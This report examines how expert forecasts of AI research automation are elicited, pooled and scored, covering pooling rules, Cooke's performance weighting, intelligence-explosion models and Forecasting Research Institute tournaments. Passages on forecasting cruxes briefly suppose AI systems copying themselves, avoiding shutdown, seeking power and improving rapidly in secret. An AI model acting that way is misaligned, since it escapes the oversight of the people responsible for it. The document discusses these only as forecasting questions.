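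It is impossible to say how much of the change came from discussion, because participants first saw each other's forecasts and the base rates in the same phase, and there was no comparison group without discussion. Eleven people are also too few to establish that policy experts in general give higher probabilities than forecasters. Nobody will be able to score the forecasts for years, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney found only two studies of Delphi's accuracy over such long periods. They published each participant's forecasts without names.

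The strict definition of government leadership makes the 34% easy to misread. If a company built the system and the government took it over the next day, the answer would still be "no". Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after someone else had built it, and others thought officials might not pay attention until an even more capable one appeared. The remaining 66% therefore includes futures in which the government ends up in control.

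## Combining the experts' estimates

The workshop on government-led AI projects reported 34%, the simple average of 11 forecasts. Other ways of aggregating forecasts, or combining them into one, often give quite different figures.

### Three experts, three figures

Suppose three experts give full automation of AI research by the end of 2030 a 1%, 20% and 60% chance. The mean is (1 + 20 + 60) / 3, or 27%. The median is the middle estimate, 20%. A third rule uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 0.01/0.99, 0.2/0.8 and 0.6/0.4, or about 0.0101, 0.25 and 1.5. The geometric mean of the odds is the cube root of their product:

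∛(0.0101 × 0.25 × 1.5) ≈ 0.156

Converted back into a probability, this is 0.156 / 1.156, or about 13.5%.

The mean suits a reader who thinks any of the three experts could be right and has no idea which. It also keeps forecasts for different periods consistent, since the average chances for the years to 2030 and for 2031 to 2035 add up to the average chance for the whole period. But differences between very low probabilities hardly affect the mean. If the first expert had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would have fallen by only a third of a percentage point.

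The median depends only on the middle of the group's estimates, so one extreme or mistyped answer hardly changes it. Francis Galton argued for the median on democratic principles in a 1907 letter to Nature, because a majority would vote against any other figure as too high or too low (Wallis, 2014).

A move from 1% to 2% in one expert's estimate changes the geometric mean of odds about as much as a move from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the expert's odds. If a new result doubles every expert's odds, the pooled figure becomes 23.8%, whether the organisers pool the estimates before or after the update. The arithmetic mean becomes 36.8% if the experts update first, but 42.5% if the organisers average first. But one very confident expert can dominate the geometric mean. An answer of 0.01% from the first expert would cut the pooled figure from 13.5% to 3.2%, and an answer of zero would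 make it zero.

| | Pooled estimate | Brier score if automation happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.5% | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Average of the experts' own scores | | 0.59 | 0.13 |

The mean never scores worse than the experts' average score, whether or not automation happens. The other two rules lack that guarantee, and here they score worse than the experts' average if automation happens. Organisers should choose a rule before they see the estimates, so that they can't pick whichever figure they like.

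### Pushing the estimate away from 50%

Sometimes a group should be more confident than any of its members. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that triples the odds. Each now says 75%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by nine and say 90%, but the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 75%. Extremising corrects this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the estimate away from 50%. Here, squaring the odds gives 90%. If both experts had found the same evidence, however, 75% would be right without extremising.

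Extremising also assumes a starting point of 50%. If the two experts had each started at 5% and moved to 20% on separate evidence, their combined evidence would justify an estimate of about 54%. Squaring the odds would instead cut the estimate to 6%.

Extremising assumes that the experts hold different evidence and share a starting point, and neither assumption fits full automation well. The experts rely on much of the same evidence, a good discussion shares the rest, and they have no agreed starting point. Organisers could choose how far to extremise by checking what worked best on past questions, but no question about full automation has been resolved. Extremising makes more sense for short-term forecasts from people who worked separately.

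### Testing the experts first

All of these rules treat the experts equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed an alternative in the late 1980s that he calls the classical model. It gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each question, experts give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

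These values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers over many questions. If an expert answers ten seed questions and the intervals contain 3, 3, 2 and 2 of the true answers, half of the true answers are outside a range that should have contained 90% of them. The model measures this mismatch by relative information, the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the intervals, where *s* is the observed share and *p* is the expected share.

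| Interval | Expected share *p* | Observed share *s* | *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.538 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.122 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.277 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.531 |

The test statistic is twice the number of questions times this total, or 2 × 10 × 0.531, which is about 10.6. For a well-calibrated expert, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals. The resulting p-value, 0.014, is the expert's calibration score. It means that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly only about 1.4% of the time. An expert with 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers in the four intervals would score 0.83.

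Ten questions are not many, since on average only half a true answer should fall in each of a perfect expert's outer intervals. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, acknowledges that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, but such differences are common. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 studies on subjects such as ice sheets and invasive carp, and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. In a later article, they reported that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

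An expert could be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also scores informativeness. The score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one (or one that is flat on a logarithmic scale) over a range that covers everyone's answers. If that range is 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60, whose estimates span half the width, scores 1.15.

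An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness. Suppose the expert with a calibration score of 0.014 gives narrower ranges than the one with a score of 0.83. Their products are 0.016 and 0.46, so the overconfident expert gets about 3% of the weight. The model also gives no weight to experts below a cut-off, which the analyst chooses so that the combined distribution scores best.

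The organisers then use these weights to average the experts' whole distributions, rather than just the ends of their ranges as in the IDEA example. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) point out in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the ends did little harm in the IDEA example because the ranges overlapped heavily.

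Averaging experts' medians can also give a poor estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200, and the average of the experts' medians was 533. The median of their averaged distributions was close to 200, even with equal weights. Across 49 studies, averaged medians typically had 1.46 times the error of the equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for distributions and averaging those instead of the medians, which requires no seed questions.

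### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance weights will look good on the seed questions because those questions were used to set them. They beat equal weights on those questions in 32 of the 33 studies. Beating equal weights on other questions is a harder test.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested this by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest, and using them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 21% of the time.

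Cooke replied in *Response to discussants* (2008) that this test is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. Colson and Cooke give the example of two experts who say a coin has an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail to use as the test, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. Removing a head instead lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%.

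Cooke instead took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each, split each study's questions in half, and used each half to set weights for the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins, and for 20 or more it is 0.0047. The two comparisons from each study also aren't independent, because they involve the same experts. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two, and won one of the two in the remaining two studies. Leaving out those last two studies, nine or more wins out of 11 would happen by chance about 3% of the time. This is still decent evidence, though weaker than Cooke's figure implies.

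The later evidence is better. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set weights and the rest to test them, for every possible split. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later raised the count to 42 of 49. Results still vary a lot between studies. In one with eight experts, performance weights scored less than half as well as equal weights.

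Performance weights score better in these comparisons because they give narrower ranges. On new questions, the average calibration score across the 49 studies was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights were about twice as informative. The extra informativeness is worth the lower calibration score to an engineer who needs a usable range, but someone planning for an intelligence explosion may care more about not being surprised. These papers also compare the methods using the performance-weighting model's own score, calibration multiplied by informativeness, and Cooke co-wrote all of them. Other researchers can check the work because the data are public, and Colson and Cooke used code by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, who had also found that performance weights did better.

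Clemen also asked whether the model rewards experts for answering each question honestly. It scores a whole set of answers, so an expert could in principle get a good calibration score by giving nine very wide ranges and one very narrow one. The informativeness score penalises this only mildly, because calibration usually affects the weights much more than informativeness does.

Cooke replies that rewarding honesty on each question is a different goal from finding good experts. He imagines two weather forecasters who give the same probabilities over 1,000 days, from 5% to 95%. For the first, rain falls exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it never falls when the forecast is below 50% and always falls when it is above. The second has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, despite being badly calibrated. Cooke considers this a flaw in such scores. But the second forecaster can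 tell wet days from dry ones perfectly, and anyone who noticed the pattern could correct the percentages. If organisers have enough past forecasts to make that correction, the expert with the better Brier score may be the more useful one.

### Seed questions for AI research

Good seed questions resemble the questions organisers want answered. Resources for the Future lists examples from earlier studies, which used animals' responses to a dose as a proxy for humans' responses, and weekly interest rates as a proxy for quarterly ones. For AI research automation, organisers could ask experts in January to predict the best RE-Bench score by June, the longest time horizon METR will have measured by September, and the share of code written by AI in Anthropic's next disclosure. They could then score every expert within a year.

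Questions about benchmark scores stop distinguishing between experts once AI systems approach the maximum score. An employee may already know a figure that their company is about to disclose, so a question about it can test access to information rather than judgement.

A bigger problem is that the answers to seed questions tend to be correlated. The calibration test assumes they are independent, but one unexpectedly good model could push all ten above an expert's 95% values. The test would then give a p-value below one in a trillion, even though this would happen to a well-calibrated expert about 5% of the time if a single surprise determined all ten answers. An expert who expected rapid progress could also get a large weight from one lucky year. Organisers should therefore spread seed questions over several years and include some that don't depend on the latest model, such as how well small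 experiments predicted the results of large ones in unpublished projects.

Even when the seed questions are well chosen, experts who do well on them may not do well on the target questions. Cross-validation shows that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others, but it seldom tests the target questions because, as Colson and Cooke acknowledge, the answers to those rarely become known. In the dose example, biology gives some reason to expect animals and humans to respond similarly, but there is no comparable link between next year's benchmarks and full automation.

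Some questions may have no experts, in the sense of people who can predict the answer. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), by M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, covers which topics have such experts and which don't. In his slides for *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based partly on that article, Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it. He is most doubtful about predictions that depend on how individuals and societies behave, and least doubtful about those that rest on empirical science and well-validated models. Predicting how well an AI agent will do on a coding test next year is fairly close to the second kind, while predicting what companies and governments will do after full automation is much closer to the first.

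Performance weights are therefore reasonable for forecasts of the next year or two. For full automation, organisers could use seed questions to identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow, then publish results with and without the weights. Readers could then see how much the results depend on the assumption that short-term skill carries over to long-term forecasts. The difference may be small in a large group. *How to weight scientists' probabilities is not a big problem* (1999) argues that when judges' opinions are positively correlated, the choice of weights matters less as the number of judges grows. But most workshops are small, and the classical model often puts most of the weight on one or two people.

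### When a single number misleads

Morgan generally prefers to show the range of experts' judgements rather than combine them, because if the experts have very different models of how the world works, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's opinion.

If five of ten experts give an intelligence explosion a 2% chance because they expect a bottleneck, and the other five give it 70% because they consider the bottleneck avoidable, the mean is 36%, a figure that none of them holds. The mean also depends on who is invited. With eight experts from the lower group and two from the higher one, it is 15.6%. With those numbers reversed, it is 56.4%, and the median rises from 2% to 70%. Morgan selects experts to cover all the main perspectives in a field and doesn't try to represent how many people hold each, so an average over his participants would have no clear meaning.

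Morgan says that organisers should definitely not combine experts' distributions if they will feed the result into a non-linear model, in which the output isn't simply proportional to the inputs. Suppose a model multiplies the growth of the research workforce by the share of that workforce that computing power can keep busy. One expert expects 100 times the workforce with 10% of it busy, and another expects 10 times the workforce with all of it busy. Both therefore expect research to go ten times faster. Averaging each input first gives 55 times the workforce with 55% of it busy, which makes research about thirty times faster. The organisers should run the model separately for each expert, which in this case would show that the two agree on how much faster research will go.

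There is also a case for pooling, because a government has to decide what to do, and any decision implicitly gives some weight to each cluster. If officials receive ten charts and no summary, they may follow the expert they know best. An official who thinks the two clusters are equally likely to be right can reasonably use 36% to decide whether a measure is worth its cost. But the official also needs to know that this figure averages 2% and 70%, because a study of the disputed bottleneck could then move the estimate a long way in either direction. If every expert had said 36%, there might be little left to find out.

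Organisers should therefore publish each expert's distribution without naming the expert, group the experts by the mechanism they expect, and give the experts' reasons. They can add a pooled figure if they name the pooling rule and show how the figure changes with the balance between the groups. The reasons need numbers beside them because words alone are too vague. Morgan reports that when members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the word "likely", the lowest probability they thought it could describe varied between members by a factor of about 10,000.

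Morgan also has a method for finding the reasons. He gives experts a set of cards, each naming a factor that may affect the answer, along with some blank ones. They rank the cards by how strongly each factor influences the outcome, then again by how much it contributes to their uncertainty. An AI researcher might put the supply of chips near the top of the first ranking and lower in the second, because it matters a lot but is fairly predictable. If the two clusters put different cards at the top of the second ranking, the organisers know where to look for the source of the disagreement.

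## Disagreements that remain after discussion

Participants at the CSET workshop who argued about the pace of automation often had different processes in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four such processes and report that the differences between them easily led people to talk past each other.

### Explosion, fizzle, bottleneck or new work

In the explosion model, AI does a growing share of AI research, and each improvement speeds up the next. AI might make research 20% faster at first, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times faster. Some tasks are hard to automate for a while, but faster research soon makes it possible. People end up with nothing left to do, and AI becomes far more capable than they are.

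In the fizzle model, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but each round of work yields too little improvement to keep the process going, and capabilities level off fairly early.

Another model uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

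1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If 90% of the work becomes 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9% of the original total time. The other 10% takes as long as before. The whole job therefore takes 10.9% of the original time, which makes it about 9.2 times faster. Even if AI did the 90% instantly, the whole job would be only 10 times faster.

| Share of the work that becomes 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
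|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

In the workshop's version, AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still have to devise new research programmes or operate the data centres. Research speeds up to a pace people can manage but is never fully automated.

In the "expanding pie" model, work that AI can't do keeps appearing. For example, once agents run thousands of experiments a day, people may have to work out which results to believe, a job that hardly existed before. Progress may be very rapid, but people remain central to it.

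A company where AI does 90% of the work could look much the same under all four models. It would work several times faster than before, and its staff would do the remaining 10%. The models differ on whether AI also takes over that 10%, whether new work replaces it, and what happens after that.

### Untestable, or slow to test?

People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away evidence against their view. Someone who expects slow progress may take AI models' struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress can reply that the models have poor software tools and will catch up once the tools improve. Similarly, when AI takes over more research tasks, the fast-progress side expects this to speed up the automation of the rest. The slow-progress side can reply that AI has taken the tasks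 that are easiest to define and check, and that automation will soon stall.

Both replies leave a view testable, because each contains a prediction. If poor tools are the problem, models should improve soon after better tools arrive. If AI has automated only the easy tasks, it should do much worse on "messy" tasks, which have vague goals or depend on other people. A view becomes untestable if its holder won't say how long they would wait for the prediction to come true before changing their mind.

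The evidence can still take years to accumulate. Suppose one camp gives a certain benchmark result a 90% chance and the other gives it 80%. If the result occurs, someone undecided should multiply the odds in favour of the first camp by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Shifting the odds tenfold would take about 20 independent results like this. A single result that one camp thought 90% likely and the other thought 9% likely would shift them by the same amount.

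Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly, because people and institutions take time to adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how readers judge this view. Rapid effects, however, would count against it. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if AI that can do virtually everything people can is in use within a decade.

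The explosion and fizzle models will take longer to tell apart. They differ mainly in what happens when AI does nearly all of the research, so an uneventful decade of partial automation would not rule out either of them.

### Does progress feed on itself?

A model needs some value for the returns to research effort, *r*, to predict an explosion or a fizzle. In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues show where the threshold of 1 comes from. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the effective amount of research labour. They assume that

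growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

where λ measures how much extra labour adds to progress and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After full automation, the labour comes from the software itself, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

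λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across the three subfields behind the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster after eight or nine doublings, which together take about 17 months.

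Small changes in these numbers greatly change the result. In the calculation above, software becomes about 370 times better by the time progress is ten times faster. If λ exceeded β by only 0.1 (making *r* about 1.1), the same acceleration would take five years and require software to become ten billion times better. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. If *r* were only slightly above 1, AI could reach those limits before anyone saw an explosion.

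The data can't rule out a value below 1 either. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one lies entirely above 1. All three estimates could also be wrong in the same direction, for several reasons. Researchers estimated *r* from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and may have credited software with gains that came from more computing power. They counted research labour by the number of people publishing papers, which could bias the result either way. They also measured how efficiently developers train models, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently the models run. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, so the true value could be higher.

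Even a high value of *r* would not guarantee an explosion, because the formula leaves out most other things that could slow research.

| Friction | Possible way round it | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | Predict the results of large experiments from small ones | Whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs |
| Training data | Let AI practise on problems with answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and coding | How well this works in fields such as biology, where feedback is slower and costs more |
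| Tasks that are hard to automate | Automate everything else fast enough | Which tasks will remain hard, and how much they will hold back the rest |
| Slow steps, such as long training runs | Keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one | How far this can go |

Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion, consistent with existing evidence, but that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start one. Their paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so serious people find the argument plausible. But people usually join a paper because they broadly agree with it, so the 22 are not a representative sample of expert opinion. Two of them, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had already published a 2025 paper on whether automated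 research would cause an explosion.

Forecasters can also change their minds a great deal for reasons other than new evidence about AI. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a new version of its forecasting model. Its median date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, improvements to the model changed the group's views more than new evidence did.

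The group attributes about two years of the five-year delay to expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. The group attributes another year to including the computing power that experiments need, another to projecting slower growth in computing power and staff, and the last to updated estimates of other quantities. Only 0.6 of that last year comes from slower than expected growth in time horizons at an 80% success rate.

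The new model is also less favourable to an explosion than Chan and colleagues' central estimates. In its median case, if only AI's judgement about which experiments to run improved after full automation, each doubling of the speed-up AI gives to research would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Chan and colleagues count all software improvements and this calculation isolates one skill. Still, both groups take an intelligence explosion seriously, and Chan and colleagues' central estimates imply one while the new model's median case does not. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, thinks that for now, disputes about how to model the period after full automation matter more than evidence about particular parameter values.

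### Two attempts at persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether experts would agree if they argued for long enough, though both tests concerned the risk of catastrophe, not the automation of research.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 forecasters went through four stages of deliberation, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described a plan to team superforecasters with specialists on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and to forecast over periods from under three years to over thirty. Because forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored for a very long time, the institute also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

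The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. The institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

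Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their own views because forecasts about the distant future carry little risk of embarrassment. The people most convinced of the risk from AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones, which fits this explanation. But anyone who expects a few ordinary years followed by an intelligence explosion would forecast the same way. Those most convinced of the risk also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts, which is harder to explain by a sincere belief in an explosion.

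The format may partly explain why disagreements remained. In the comments on the announcement, one participant recalls often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten most of the subject by the time it came. Another wanted to set up calls because written comment threads seemed inadequate. A third commenter cites dropout rates of 19% for the superforecasters and 51% for the experts.

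The institute dealt with some of these problems in a smaller project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree study their disagreement together. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group were 11 specialists, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, participants read background material and debated online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

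The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments from the project. The organisers had also chosen people who disagreed strongly, and people who give extreme first answers often give less extreme second ones even when nothing has persuaded them. The five-point fall is therefore weak evidence of persuasion. Rosenberg and Karger later published the study in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

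Lack of effort or understanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of it. One of the best cruxes participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expects the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

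Both groups expected that by 2100 there would be powerful AI, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas of thought. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. They also gave similar chances that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. But they disagreed widely about how soon AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

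This disagreement is the closest the project came to research automation, because an intelligence explosion is one reason to expect powerful AI to become dominant within years instead of centuries. The institute doesn't know why the sceptics expected such a long delay, but it reports that they tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

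The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The sceptics' top cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group's were about research on keeping AI's goals in line with people's. A study that answered one group's questions might not change the other's views. Both groups did find one question highly informative: whether their peers would change their minds. If they were relying on each other's judgement, a whole group could stay wrong while its members waited for one another to change position.

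Convergence may be too much to expect of such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations and found that the most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. All of these scholars had finished their projects, so the study can't show how many others gave up.

### When a crux doesn't bring people together

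Some events would change the forecasts of only one side in a dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute measures a question's "value of information", meaning how much its answer would be likely to change someone's forecast. In the institute's example, a forecaster called Eve puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 3% and would still say 3% after a deadly cyberattack, so a question about cyberattacks has no value of information for her.

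Even an event that matters a great deal to both sides may leave their disagreement as large as before. Suppose two sides are forecasting an intelligence explosion, and *C* is a possible event, such as an AI system independently finding a much better way to train models.

| | If *C* occurs | If *C* doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|
| Side A's forecast | 50% | 30% |
| Side B's forecast | 17% | 2% |
| Gap | 33 points | 28 points |

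Side A's forecast is 20 points higher if *C* occurs than if it doesn't, and side B's is more than eight times as high. But the two forecasts differ by about 30 points in either case.

If both sides give *C* a 40% chance, side A's overall forecast is 38% and side B's is 8%, a gap of 30 points. The expected gap once they learn whether *C* occurred is 0.4 × 33 + 0.6 × 28, which is also 30. The two gaps are always equal if the sides agree on how likely *C* is and the same side has the higher forecast whether or not *C* occurs, so one outcome can narrow the gap only if the other widens it.

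Now suppose that side A gives *C* an 80% chance and side B gives it 10%. Their overall forecasts are 46% and 3.5%, a gap of 42.5 points. The gap will shrink to 33 or 28 points, depending on whether *C* happens, because either outcome will surprise one side. An event is generally likely to bring people's forecasts closer together only if they disagree about whether it will happen.

The CSET workshop failed to find near-term disagreements, so the next few years may teach both sides a lot without bringing them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute reaches a similar conclusion from its own project, arguing that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

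In METR's pilot survey, the gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 12 points to 2.5 when they assumed that AI would beat people at month-long research projects. This looks less encouraging when the opposite outcome is considered. If both groups had given the assumption a 30% chance, their forecasts for the case where AI fell short would have to differ by about 16 points. That number is rough because the pilot's figures are medians, which don't average exactly this way.

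Measuring disagreement in percentage points can also hide convergence that matters for policy. In the example, side A's forecast is 15 times side B's if *C* doesn't occur, but only three times side B's if it does. Under the simple cost-benefit rule, the most worth spending on a precaution is proportional to the probability of the disaster. When side B moves from 2% to 17%, it should therefore accept precautions that cost up to eight and a half times as much, including many that side A already wanted. The two sides would then agree on more precautions, even though the gap between their forecasts in percentage points would be wider.

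### What the rival authors agreed on

Carlini wrote the first draft of the *Common Ground* essay in Asterisk, and the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Much of it concerns "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
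|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. | How much this says about AI's ability to do real jobs |
| Everyday tasks | In 2029 AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably. | Whether developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years or need much longer |
| Strong AGI | It probably won't arrive before 2029. | Whether AI companies can build it in the lab, or only through slow feedback from the real world |
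| Self-improvement | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. | Whether automated research would lead to rapid gains or run into other bottlenecks |
| Safety | Nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and AI should not control critical systems. | Whether other safeguards would be enough to control strong AGI |

They also agree about partial automation. Until strong AGI is close, they expect automating one part of AI research to make another part the bottleneck, so progress will speed up, but not dramatically. This is essentially the Amdahl's law model. *AI 2027* accepts it for now but predicts that it will stop applying when AI can do the remaining tasks too. Evidence that people are still the bottleneck at AI companies therefore does little to undermine *AI 2027*.

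Some of the agreements are weaker than they look. Both sides agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade, but this nearly follows from their definition of it. Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, only just agree that it probably won't arrive before 2029, since their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. These dates were two to four years later than their April 2025 ones, partly because of events and partly because of changes to their model.

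They agree more firmly on policy. They want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They also think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. None of these positions depends on when strong AGI arrives.

The workshop's subject matters much more to one side than to the other. Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, considers self-improving AI a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it isn't a crux for them, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, where better design can't remove them. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. But organisers who want to know what would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds should also ask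 how quickly hospitals, farms and law firms can adopt AI. The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading today, which researchers could measure now.

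## How expert forecasts of AI progress have turned out

No one can score a forecast of full automation yet, but many of experts' shorter-term predictions about AI can now be checked. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters debated for months without changing each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved. These covered AI and other subjects, such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the institute's September 2025 report on the results.

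The table combines the tournament's AI and climate results with those of later exercises. A "chance" is the probability forecasters gave to an outcome that then occurred.

| Date of forecast | Group | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | Tournament | Chance of the score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | Experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | Occurred |
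| June–October 2022 | Tournament | Chance of the score AI reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | Experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2% | Occurred |
| June–October 2022 | Tournament | Chance of the score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | Experts 43.5%, superforecasters 20.1% | Occurred |
| June–October 2022 | Tournament | Chance of AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Occurred in July 2025 |
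| June–October 2022 | Tournament | Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | Experts $3.50/kg, superforecasters $4.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| June–October 2022 | Tournament | Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | Experts 0.60 million tonnes, superforecasters 0.32 million | 0.01 million tonnes |
| Around the start of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | Best RE-Bench score in 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
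| Around the start of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | Best score on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Around the start of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | Best score on Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Around the start of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | Best score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
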